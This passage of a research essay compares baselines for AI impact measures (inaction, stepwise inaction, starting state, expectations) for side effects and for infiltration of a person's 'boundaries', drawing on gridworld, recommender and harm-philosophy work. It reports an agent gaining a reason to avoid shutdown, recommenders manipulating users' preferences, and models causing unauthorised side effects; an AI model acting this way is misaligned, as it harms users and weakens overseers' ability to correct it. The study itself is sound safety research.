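Stepwise inaction performed best in these tests, and for a while it seemed to be the right baseline. However, none of the tests required the agent to start something harmful to do its job.

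### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the missing case. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

The stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the wind will break the vase. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase would also break if it did nothing, so leaving adds no penalty and the agent goes to the shop without closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

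Closing the door is offsetting, because the agent undoes its own action, just as it did when it put the vase back on the belt. But people want the agent to close the door. A baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to clean up. Keeping that incentive can lead the agent to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues say the difference depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent takes the vase off the belt to save it, but opens the door only to get to the shop.

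They propose returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to discourage the agent from putting the vase back on the belt. The agent would receive a reward in every state where the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back. They think this is reasonable to ask of the designer, who already has to specify the task and still wouldn't have to list everything the agent must leave alone.

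Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- States in which the task is complete can still contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue those states anyway.
- Many tasks have no finished state. They produce reward bit by bit, so the designer can't point to the states that should keep paying.
- An agent that goes on collecting reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

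The third objection seems the most damaging for a safety method, because the solution replaces a small misbehaviour with one that could make every other misbehaviour harder to correct. The second objection means that the solution works only for tasks like fetching and carrying.

Lindner and colleagues would rather draw the distinction with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The baseline would stop the agent from undoing anything that the finished task causes, such as the survival of the vase, but allow it to undo everything else, such as the open door. They say that extending this to tasks without a goal state is an open problem. Because the rule covers every effect of the finished task, it also gives the agent no incentive to repair any harm the finished task causes, a drawback they don't discuss.

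### Keeping future tasks possible

Side effects matter partly because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The 2020 paper's main proposal therefore gives the agent an extra reward for how well it could perform a possible future task, which is to reach a state drawn at random from all those someone might ask it to reach.

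On its own, this extra reward causes interference. The paper's smallest example has two states. Suppose that in x₀ a meal is whole and in x₁ someone has eaten it. The world moves from x₀ to x₁ by default and can't go back, but the agent is able to prevent the move. From x₀ both states are still reachable, while from x₁ only x₁ is. Staying in x₀ therefore earns more extra reward than letting the meal go whenever

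F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities of a future task that requires x₀ or x₁. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a reason to protect the meal from the diner unless the second task is at least ten times as likely as the first.

The example also illustrates the paper's definition of interference. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can do better than the baseline policy, which represents the default course of action, when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward is left.

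To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal, so the slower of the two sets the value:

V(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N(s), N(s′)) ]

N(s) and N(s′) are the numbers of steps needed to reach the goal from the real agent's state and from the reference agent's state. If the reference agent could never restore the eaten meal, the real agent gains nothing by keeping the meal whole. The larger of the two numbers is never less than N(s′), so no policy can earn a reward greater than γ^N(s′), which is what an agent following the baseline policy would get.

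The proof applies only to deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same result. In those environments, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. An appendix explains how chance affects the method. Suppose the agent stands idle in a room, and 10% of the time a person comes in and knocks over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person in those cases nor break the vase in the other 90%.

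The incentive to interfere returns when chance plays out separately for the agent and the reference agent. Suppose a future task needs the vase whole and there is no discounting. If the agent follows the baseline policy, its vase survives with probability 0.9. The reference agent's vase has the same chance, but in a separate draw, so both survive with probability 0.81. The agent can raise this to 0.9 by stopping the person, so it gains by interfering. If both agents faced the same draw, the probability would be 0.9 whether or not the agent interfered. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's world with one in which chance turned out the same way, for example by fixing the random seed of a simulation, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

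The experiments covered only simple deterministic cases. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, such as dishes the agent took. In the coin tests, boxes stood between the agent and some coins, and pushing a box into a spot it couldn't be moved out of counted as a side effect. The vase in this study stood on the shortest path to the goal, not on a belt.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
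|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Neural network estimate, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network estimate, baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

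Adding the baseline policy made a difference only on the sushi test, the only test where someone else was acting. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle that case, but it failed to remove about a third of the side effects.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these inaction baselines rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, or at least a fair comparison. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a motorway, and the car will crash if the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline starts from a moving car at every step, so it compares each action with a crash. A baseline that starts from the beginning has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving.

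Krakovna and colleagues had noticed this in 2018. On a winding road, the default outcome is always a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car would not be penalized for it. They suggested "follow the road" as a better default but saw no way to define such defaults for every task.

Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, say it should represent what happens by default, however bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. Using the default works for the sushi belt, where the agent is a bystander, but works badly once the agent has a job that others depend on, because the default then includes the damage from abandoning the job.

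One possible solution is to compare the agent with someone who would do the job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent can hand each decision to a human, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always defers to the human. On the motorway, this means comparing the agent with a human driver instead of an empty seat. However, this baseline sets a standard for the agent's performance, whereas the side-effects literature uses baselines to measure change. It also requires a human who can do the job, and such a person may be hard to find for the tasks people most want to automate.

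### When every action looks large

Many real environments are chaotic, so tiny differences grow into big ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot may alter the later weather just by moving about. The later state then looks completely different from what it would have been if the robot had stood still, so every action carries a heavy penalty. If the designer sets λ high, the robot does nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the robot moves, it may no longer avoid real harm, since the measure doesn't distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of these consequences.

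A coarser description of the world helps only partly. It still includes the weather, and an advanced system might change how it represents the world to predict better.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories. This means estimating how likely each outcome is under the agent's actions and under the baseline's, then measuring how far apart the two distributions are. Small disturbances from other sources then average out. In 2021 they knew of no method that had put this into practice.

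This is nearly the opposite of what Krakovna and colleagues wanted for the vase and the visitor. Suppose the agent stops the visitor in the 10% of cases when they would have broken the vase, and breaks it itself in one ninth of the others. The vase still ends up broken 10% of the time. If we compare only the final state of the vase, the distributions with and without the agent's actions are identical. The agent therefore receives no penalty, although it interferes with the visitor in some cases and breaks the vase in others. Comparing single histories would detect both acts, but would also count every change in the weather. A more detailed description of the outcome might detect them, but would also count some of the chaotic changes. Anyone who computes infiltration, which is an average over probabilities, faces the same choice.

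Even with a good baseline and measure, the penalty's scale, λ, is hard to set. The range of useful values can be very narrow, so a designer who starts high and lowers λ in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Lindner and colleagues also describe a chemical plant where the agent's penalty depends on the mass of the waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and no value of λ fixes that. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the scale during use to keep the rate of undesirable outcomes near a chosen target.

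### What later work changed

Researchers have since taken impact measures beyond small grids. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility significantly reduced side effects in more complex environments without anyone specifying which effects to avoid. It also notes that some environments have no action equivalent to doing nothing, so the usual baselines don't apply there.

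The choice of baseline has changed less. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, because that baseline avoids penalising the same action repeatedly and assigns no penalty to inaction. Neither reason addresses the open-door case. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the old form of the penalty, subtracting β times a rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer must still supply that action, either by specifying it in advance or by taking it from a baseline policy.

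Some recent proposals turn that decision into an agreement between people. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for pricing the side effects of AI agents, in which a contract states in advance what counts as doing nothing in each situation. This prevents the agent's operator from later picking whichever default gives the lowest price.

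*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges side effects by what the user has authorised, so a model may rewrite an entire database if the user asked for that, but even one unrequested calendar change counts against it. In its benchmark of 201 office tasks, 11 frontier models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The risk was highest when requests were ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks that contained a trap but no ambiguity.

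## Should the baseline be no action or the status quo?

A raw infiltration score also counts viruses and other people's intrusions, so it can't show how much of the leakage is due to the AI. Two baselines from the research on side effects, inaction and the starting state, could correct for this. Applying either to a boundary requires first choosing whether to compare the amount of leakage or the inner states, and these comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

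### Two ways to subtract the background

Write φ_π for the world distribution when the acting system follows its policy π, and φ₀ for the distribution when it does nothing. The obvious correction is to subtract one infiltration score from the other:

Score difference = Infil(φ_π) − Infil(φ₀)

If the person scores 0.03 bits per step both with and without the AI, the AI adds nothing.

The alternative ignores leakage and compares what happens inside the protected system:

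Inner-state shift = D( P_π(V₁, …, V_T) ‖ P₀(V₁, …, V_T) )

P_π and P₀ give the probability of each whole sequence of inner states under the two policies, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The comparison uses whole sequences because an AI could make two states strictly alternate without changing how often each occurs. Lindner and colleagues suggested nearly the same comparison for states of the world.

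Suppose a hospital patient is equally likely to sleep deeply or lightly each night. A machine that the patient can't perceive can change this by giving a sedative, which always brings deep sleep, or a stimulant, which always brings light sleep.

| What the machine does each night | Score difference (bits per night) | Inner-state shift (bits per night) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the sedative | 0 | 1 |
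| Tosses a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and gives the sedative on heads and the stimulant on tails | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Does the same with a fair coin | 1 | 0 |

The regular sedative again adds no infiltration, but the patient now sleeps deeply every night, so the shift is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. With the fair coin, the machine determines every night's sleep, but the patient sleeps deeply as often as before and in no new pattern, so only the score difference detects the machine's control.

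Whenever the machine acts, the infiltration and the inner-state shift add up to 1. This follows from the earlier identity, in which the average divergence from a baseline q equals the infiltration plus D(p̄ ‖ q), because D(p̄ ‖ q) is the inner-state shift when q is the distribution under inaction. Reporting the sum would therefore catch the machine however it chose its drugs.

The calculation is this simple only because nothing leaks in while the machine is idle. If the boundary already leaks, the score difference depends on how much. In the earlier example of a process that copies an outside bit into the viscera, an AI that raises the chance of copying from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.03 bits. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.47 bits, about sixteen times as much for the same increase in probability. The first intrusion on an intact person therefore adds the least to the score, which seems backwards for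 a safety measure.

The drawback of the inner-state shift is that it includes whatever reaches the viscera through the senses, so even a "good morning" from the AI counts. One could compare only how the system responds to given perceptions, but then lies and threats would again not count. The shift also becomes infinite if the AI produces an inner state that would never otherwise occur. A bounded measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, avoids this problem.

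### Three cases under three baselines

The table below uses the inner-state shift because persuasive messages arrive through the senses, so the score difference would be zero. For the starting-state baseline, the shift is measured from the person's inner states when the AI began.

| Case | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus spreads while the AI stands by | No shift | No shift | Large shift, although the AI did nothing |
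| An AI sends unrequested persuasive messages | The whole change of mind that the messages caused | The extra effect of each message, given the earlier ones | The change of mind, plus every other change since the start |
| A carer's AI stops giving scheduled medicine | The lasting effect of the doses it gave | No shift | The relapse, if the patient was well at the start |

In the virus case, the starting-state baseline gives the AI a reason to interfere, as it did in the sushi gridworld. An AI trying to keep a person's inner states unchanged could lock the front door to keep visitors out.

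The messages register under all three baselines, but the amount of influence attributed to the AI differs. Suppose the person was already changing their mind after talking to friends. A comparison with the starting state counts the friends' influence as part of the AI's, while a comparison with inaction excludes it.

The medicine case is the most awkward. If the AI had done nothing from the start, it would never have given the patient a dose. Relative to the inaction baseline, the doses are therefore influence, and stopping them moves the patient back towards the baseline. Under stepwise inaction, skipping a dose is the same as doing nothing, so it has no influence by that measure. The relapse can only show up as a change from the starting state, and if the patient was ill when the AI took over, a relapse brings them closer to that baseline too.

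The result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If nobody had ever switched the AI on, a nurse would probably have kept giving the medicine, so the relapse would show up as a large shift. If the AI is switched on but idle, the nurse may have left the job to it, and the relapse might then show up as little or no shift. The choice between these two baselines could decide whether the patient lives. Anyone who says the AI should have kept giving the medicine is appealing to a duty, which none of these baselines includes.

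### When someone else would have done it

Suppose a second machine in the corridor is programmed to give the sedative on any night when the first machine doesn't. The first machine injects the patient every night. If it had done nothing, the second would have given the same drug at the same dose, so the score difference and the inner-state shift are both zero. They are also zero for the second machine, because it never acts. The patient loses control of their sleep, but these measures identify neither machine as the cause.

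This could easily happen with commercial AI. If several companies' systems compete to persuade the same person of the same view, each company could truthfully say that the person would have adopted it even without its system.

Philosophers call this the preemption problem. It arises for the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Under this account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world without the event than they are as a result of it. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who calls such accounts dominant and thinks objections based on special cases have limited force.

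In the best-known special case, from Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. Knight has learned to control his anger a little, and if he hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. Phil is therefore better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the choking didn't harm him.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, proposes comparing the choking with Knight doing nothing. Phil would have gone about his day in peace, so the choking harmed him. Immerman's account also avoids the opposite mistake of finding harm where there is none. Suppose someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have made her happier still. The usual account implies that the kind words harmed her, while Immerman's implies that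 they helped, because it compares them with doing nothing.

This is the same as the inaction baseline, and Immerman's examples give good reason to prefer it to a baseline of what the AI would otherwise have done. An AI that manipulates someone mildly shouldn't get credit because it would otherwise have manipulated them severely. The second machine in the corridor is still a problem for this baseline, because it acts when the first machine does nothing.

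In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg argue that Immerman's account faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once. Suppose an AI gives someone a poison and a partial antidote at the same moment, and the person is ill for a day. They are worse off than if the AI had done nothing, so the antidote seems to count as a harm, although it spared them something worse. The objection has less force if we are judging the AI's whole policy, as both formulas above do, than if we are deciding which of its actions to forbid.

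Philosophers have suggested other ways out, and several of them say something about the two machines:

- **Compare with an act of another type.** According to Immerman, Hanna removes every act with the same "fundamental intention", which for Knight is to hurt Phil. Immerman replies with a Knight who also believes that a beating with a baseball bat improves people. Without the intention to hurt, this Knight would have used the bat, with worse results. For an AI, someone would also have to establish what its intention was.
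- **Blame the events together.** Neil Feit holds that several events can jointly harm a person who would have been better off had none of them occurred. But the second machine never acts, so its injection isn't an event that anyone could add to the group. In Knight's case, Feit uses his feelings of rage in place of the missing event. If the rage also caused the choking, however, removing the rage alone is enough to leave Phil unhurt, and the choking drops out of the explanation. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Plural harm*, argue that Feit's account and a later variant are both fatally flawed.
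- **Compare with the past.** *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a historical baseline, the counterpart of the starting state. Phil was unhurt before, and Knight's hands caused the change. The paper has to assume that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. Otherwise, preemption would return as soon as someone asked whether Knight caused the injury.

For boundaries, the most workable repair may be to remove the first machine's injections while keeping the second machine inactive, as it actually was. The inner-state shift is then 1 bit per night again. An investigator might use this comparison to identify which machine reached the patient. A regulator might need a different number, because the comparison describes a world that wouldn't have come about and so doesn't show whether switching off the first machine would help.

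Chance creates another difficulty. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard treatment of counterfactuals leaves the value of any event wildly indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. If the machine had not injected the patient, almost anything might have followed. They think we must either accept this indeterminacy or adopt a theory that lets us ignore atypical scenarios. The inner-state shift compares probabilities, so it gives unlikely scenarios little weight and doesn't require anyone to pick a single history, though someone still has to supply the probabilities.

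### People who are growing up or dying

The starting-state baseline avoids questions about what would have happened otherwise, but it assumes that the protected system ought to stay as it was. A comment under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives two cases in which the system can't stay the same. A baby forms inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, and the commenter asks whether they are complete at age 10, 15 or 20. A dying person may lose agency over years, until no boundary is left.

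Suppose the baseline is a baby's first week, when other people decide almost everything that enters its body. If that level of control is the standard, the same control over a teenager counts as no increase. If the standard is the baby's inner states, everything the child learns counts as a departure, and an AI that tries to minimise departures has a reason to stop the child from learning to talk.

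If a dying person's baseline is set while they are in good health, each ability they lose counts as a further change. This gives the AI a reason to resist the decline with drugs and machines that themselves bypass the senses. But a baseline set near death treats the weakened boundary as normal, so few actions would count as violations.

Healthy adults' preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships as they age, and that choosing an option can lead people to value it more. An AI that held someone to their preferences at 25 would oppose changes that most people regard as part of a normal life.

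The no-action baseline handles these cases better, because the child would grow up and the dying person would decline even without the AI. It becomes less useful when the AI helps raise the child. Without the AI, the child would have a different upbringing with its own influences, and it isn't obvious why that upbringing should count as neutral. Both baselines also require a fixed list of the variables that belong to the viscera. Before a baby's boundary has formed, there may be no such list to compare with the later one.

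### Experiments on changing preferences

Nobody appears to have computed either formula for a real person. The closest experiments concern preferences, which are one part of a person's inner state. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders, which are programs that choose what to show users. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period can get more of them by making its users easier to please, so the researchers tried to penalise it for doing so.

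They represented each user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and the item the user chose as a vector xₜ. The product uₜ·xₜ is the value the user gets from the item, which the paper calls engagement. The researchers then asked how much the user would have valued the same items had their preferences developed in a way that seemed safe:

D = Σₜ E[ uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ ]

A large D means users like what they choose mainly because the recommender has changed their preferences. But D can be small even when preferences have changed, if the users' earlier preferences happen to favour the same items.

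The paper uses two versions of uˢᵃᶠᵉ. One is the user's initial preferences, a starting-state baseline that the authors call very crude. The other, "natural preference shifts", would ideally describe someone who could see all the content and fully controlled how their own preferences changed. No such person exists, so the authors used the preferences that develop under a recommender that picks items at random. This stands in for inaction, but the user still sees whatever the catalogue contains.

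The users were simulated. They started with similar preferences and tended to adopt new ones that they expected would bring more engagement. The researchers also made users more predictable in two regions of the preference space, so that a recommender would profit from driving them there. They trained short-sighted recommenders, which maximised immediate value, and far-sighted ones, which used reinforcement learning over a longer period. The penalised versions maximised the sum of the user's current, initial and natural valuations, with equal weights. These are the cumulative averages over 1,000 runs:

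| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender produced the most engagement, but users chose items that, on balance, they would have disliked if they had used the random recommender instead. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30% and the other two values rose sharply. In this simulation, comparing the user's inner state with a baseline reduced manipulation.

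Those figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company couldn't see. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer preferences from 7,500 records of what users saw and chose, and repeated the evaluation with its estimates. The penalised recommender still ranked higher. But the far-sighted recommender without a penalty had an estimated value of 2.05 under natural preferences, while its true value was −1.09. The estimates were good enough to compare these recommenders, but a rule that accepted any recommender with a positive estimated value would have passed the most manipulative one.

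Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) later defined influence in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of θ over time more or less likely than it would be if the AI did nothing. This is a yes-or-no version of the inner-state shift, and it doesn't distinguish a good teacher's influence from a con artist's.

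The paper compares eight goals that designers might give an AI, using small invented examples. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self rates the first exposure at −100, but his converted self rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

The status quo option judges everything by the person's initial preferences. It protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the conspiracies, the AI keeps him believing them, and draws him back if he recovers. This goal also doesn't reliably prevent change. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, which turns him into someone who is miserable as a poet.

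Judging by the preferences Derek would have had without the AI gives the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. The researchers also tried forbidding any departure from the natural course of a person's preferences. That rules out influence by definition, but in most of their examples the only policy left was to do nothing. A final option allows influence if the person would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Only inaction passes this test for Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer has to choose between being very conservative and deciding which influences are acceptable. Their examples are tiny, but they assume perfect knowledge of the person, so better measurement wouldn't remove the problem.

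The two baselines can give different results, as an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) shows. Participants rated options before and after talking to either a neutral AI agent or one of two manipulative ones. The manipulative agents lowered ratings of the best options and raised ratings of harmful ones. In the financial tasks, however, the share of participants whose rating of the harmful option did not change was similar for all three agents (23.3% with the neutral agent, 23.7% and 24.6% with the manipulative ones). A test that checked only whether people's ratings had changed since before the conversation would have flagged all three agents about equally. The researchers detected the manipulation by looking at the direction of the changes and comparing them with those under the neutral agent.

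Even a neutral agent isn't the same as no agent. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far an AI may move people's preferences from what they would be under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. They offer a mathematical sketch with no experiment, and they accept some influence as natural and unavoidable. Their model separates the AI's actions from the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input, which they assign to designers and institutions. An inaction baseline would have to specify both. For example, if the baseline removes an app's messages but leaves its red badge on the home screen, it still includes the badge's influence.

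## Should the baseline be what the protected system expects?

The inaction and starting-state baselines don't account for what the protected system expects, which is partly why both work badly for the carer's AI. A patient who relies on a scheduled dose plans their life around it, so an AI that stops giving the medicine upsets those plans, regardless of what would have happened if nobody had switched the AI on. One could therefore take the patient's expectations as the baseline. A flow would then violate a boundary to the extent that it departs from the environment the protected system is prepared for.

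This baseline changes as people's lives change. A teenager expects to learn things and a dying person expects to weaken, so neither change counts for much. The baseline also doesn't require working out what a second machine in the corridor would have done, because what the patient expected of the night is a fact about the patient. However, the score no longer isolates the AI's contribution, since an unexpected infection counts in full even if the AI did nothing.

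### Critch's situation rule and the niche

The nearest thing to this baseline in Critch's work is the situation rule, the counterpart of the decision rule. It takes the system's current action, its perception and the state of the environment (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) and returns probabilities for the next perception and environment (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁). It doesn't take the viscera as an input, so it can be exactly right only if exfiltration is zero. For example, a shopper's private opinion of the goods normally doesn't affect their price. If a shop could read minds and raise the price of whatever each shopper wanted most, the rule would no longer predict prices correctly.

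In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch adds that the environment must not damage the rule's validity too much, now or later. He calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable" and suggests that low exfiltration and a hospitable environment together could define what it means for a living system to have a niche. The system survives as long as its decision rule and its situation rule don't undermine each other or themselves too badly.

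Critch doesn't use the niche as a baseline for infiltration. To use it that way, we have to ask what a system that counts on its niche would predict about its own next inner state and action, because a situation rule describes what happens outside the system and infiltration concerns the inside. The rule is also an outside observer's description. A bacterium has a niche but no beliefs about it, so "prepared for" has to mean something like "able to cope with". For people, it can also mean what they believe will happen, which is easier to put into a formula.

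### The misprediction term

Infiltration compares pₑ, the prediction for environment e, with p̄, the average prediction under φ. The expectation baseline replaces p̄ with m, the system's own prediction. As with any other baseline, the score is then the infiltration, I, plus one extra term:

Expectation score = Σₑ φ(e) D(pₑ ‖ m) = I + D(p̄ ‖ m)

This follows from multiplying and dividing by p̄(y) inside the logarithm, which splits the expression into two terms. One is the infiltration. In the other, the logarithm doesn't depend on e, so averaging over environments leaves D(p̄ ‖ m).

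The added term measures how far the system mispredicted what happens inside it. It has the same form as the Kullback–Leibler error that Critch suggests for decision rules, except that the system itself makes the prediction. A mistake about the environment adds nothing to the term if it makes no difference inside the system. For example, someone in a windowless room who wrongly believes it is raining has mispredicted the environment, but perhaps not their own next state.

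Suppose an intrusion sets one inner bit to 1 at every step, so that infiltration is zero. The score then comes entirely from misprediction and equals log₂(1/m), where m is the probability the system assigned to the bit being 1.

| Chance the system gave to the outcome | Infiltration (bits) | Misprediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 6.64 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.15 |
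| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the bit records whether there is sedative in the patient's blood, the nightly injection no longer goes undetected. If the patient thought there was only a 1% chance of sedative being there, the score is 6.64 bits. The choice of variable still matters. The same patient already slept deeply on half of all nights without the sedative, so if the bit records only whether they slept deeply, the score is about 1 bit.

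### What happens when the patient learns

Suppose a new patient thinks there is a 1% chance that this hospital sedates everyone every night, and a 99% chance that it sedates nobody. The first injection scores 6.64 bits. In the morning the patient works out what happened and becomes certain of the policy, so every later injection scores zero, and ten years of injections still total 6.64 bits. More generally, if someone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a fixed pattern of intrusions can never score more in total than log₂(1/p), where p is the probability they initially gave that pattern.

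The infiltration score does not drop when intrusions are irregular. If the machine tosses a fair coin each night to decide whether to inject, the infiltration stays at 1 bit per night even for a patient who knows exactly how the machine works. This makes some sense, because unpredictable treatment is harder to live with.

The misprediction term also counts good surprises. If a patient is 99% sure of getting an injection tonight and doesn't get it, the undisturbed night scores 6.64 bits. An AI trying to keep this score low would have a reason to keep injecting the patient.

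Critch has a broader objection to building on surprise. He compares his account with Karl Friston's active inference, which holds that living systems act to minimise surprise to their models of the world. Critch thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything, and that real organisms are more likely to exist because they keep themselves going as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise. He doubts that active inference is the right way to capture respect for boundaries as a moral precept. His objection seems to apply to the misprediction term as well, since a long-serving prisoner may face few surprises while making hardly any decisions.

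### People who have learned to expect mistreatment

Philosophers and economists call a related problem adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox's desires shift to fit what he can have without his noticing, so his contentment is not evidence that he is well off.

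The economist Amartya Sen made the same point about poverty. People who have been poor or dominated for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring their satisfaction understates how badly off they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group.

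Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it differently. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that one should look at what people are able to do and be, not only at how satisfied they are.

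These arguments concern what people want, while the misprediction term depends on what they expect to happen. The expectation baseline is therefore easier to defeat, because the victim's preferences don't have to adapt. If a woman has learned to predict that her husband will beat her every Friday, the term drops to zero, even if she hates the beatings and has never come to think them acceptable.

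Suppose two patients receive the same unrequested sedative. One has always lived at home and thought the injection had a 1% chance of happening. The other grew up in an institution where the staff sedated everybody, and thought it had a 99% chance. The misprediction is 6.64 bits for the first patient and about 0.01 bits for the second. A baseline set by what patients expect therefore gives the least protection to the people with the worst histories, which is close to the opposite of what a safety measure should do.

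A surgeon's incision is acceptable because the patient has agreed to the operation. A defender of the expectation baseline might argue that expecting an intrusion often makes it acceptable, since the patient also expects the incision. But a hostage may expect the next blow just as confidently without having agreed to it. The probability of an intrusion can be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the person consented.

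### Idealised or earlier expectations

Replacing people's actual expectations with idealised ones makes things worse if we idealise in the usual way, by imagining that the person has more information and reasons without mistakes. A perfectly informed person predicts p̄ exactly, so the misprediction term vanishes, only the infiltration is left, and the regular injection is back to zero. Better information helps someone who is wrong about the facts, but the patient from the institution already has them right.

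The idealisation would have to be moral, such as what the patient would expect if everyone treated them properly. This gives the right answer in the institution, but only because whoever chooses m has already decided what proper treatment is. The formula then measures distance from that standard but can't supply it.

Fixing expectations at an earlier date avoids that moral judgement. If we keep the patient's estimate from the day of admission, every injection scores 6.64 bits, and a year of them comes to about 2,400 bits. This improves on a baseline that learns, and the acting system gains nothing by changing what people expect after that date.

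But the earlier date has to come before the mistreatment, and a patient who grew up in the institution has no such date. Old expectations also become outdated. Someone who didn't foresee at 20 that they would marry, emigrate or need insulin would accumulate misprediction for the rest of their life. One could update m for ordinary changes and leave out the mistreatment, but telling them apart requires the judgement that fixing the date was meant to avoid.

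Critch's niche suggests an alternative baseline based on what the system can cope with instead of what it predicts. Lungs are adapted to air, and expecting smoke doesn't change that. A lethal injection would still violate the boundary of a patient who expects it, because it ends the decision-making process that the boundary protects. For gross physical harm, this baseline seems more promising than the misprediction term. It helps little with the women Nussbaum described or with the sedated patient, whose decision rules continue in a reduced form.

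### The same circle in American privacy law

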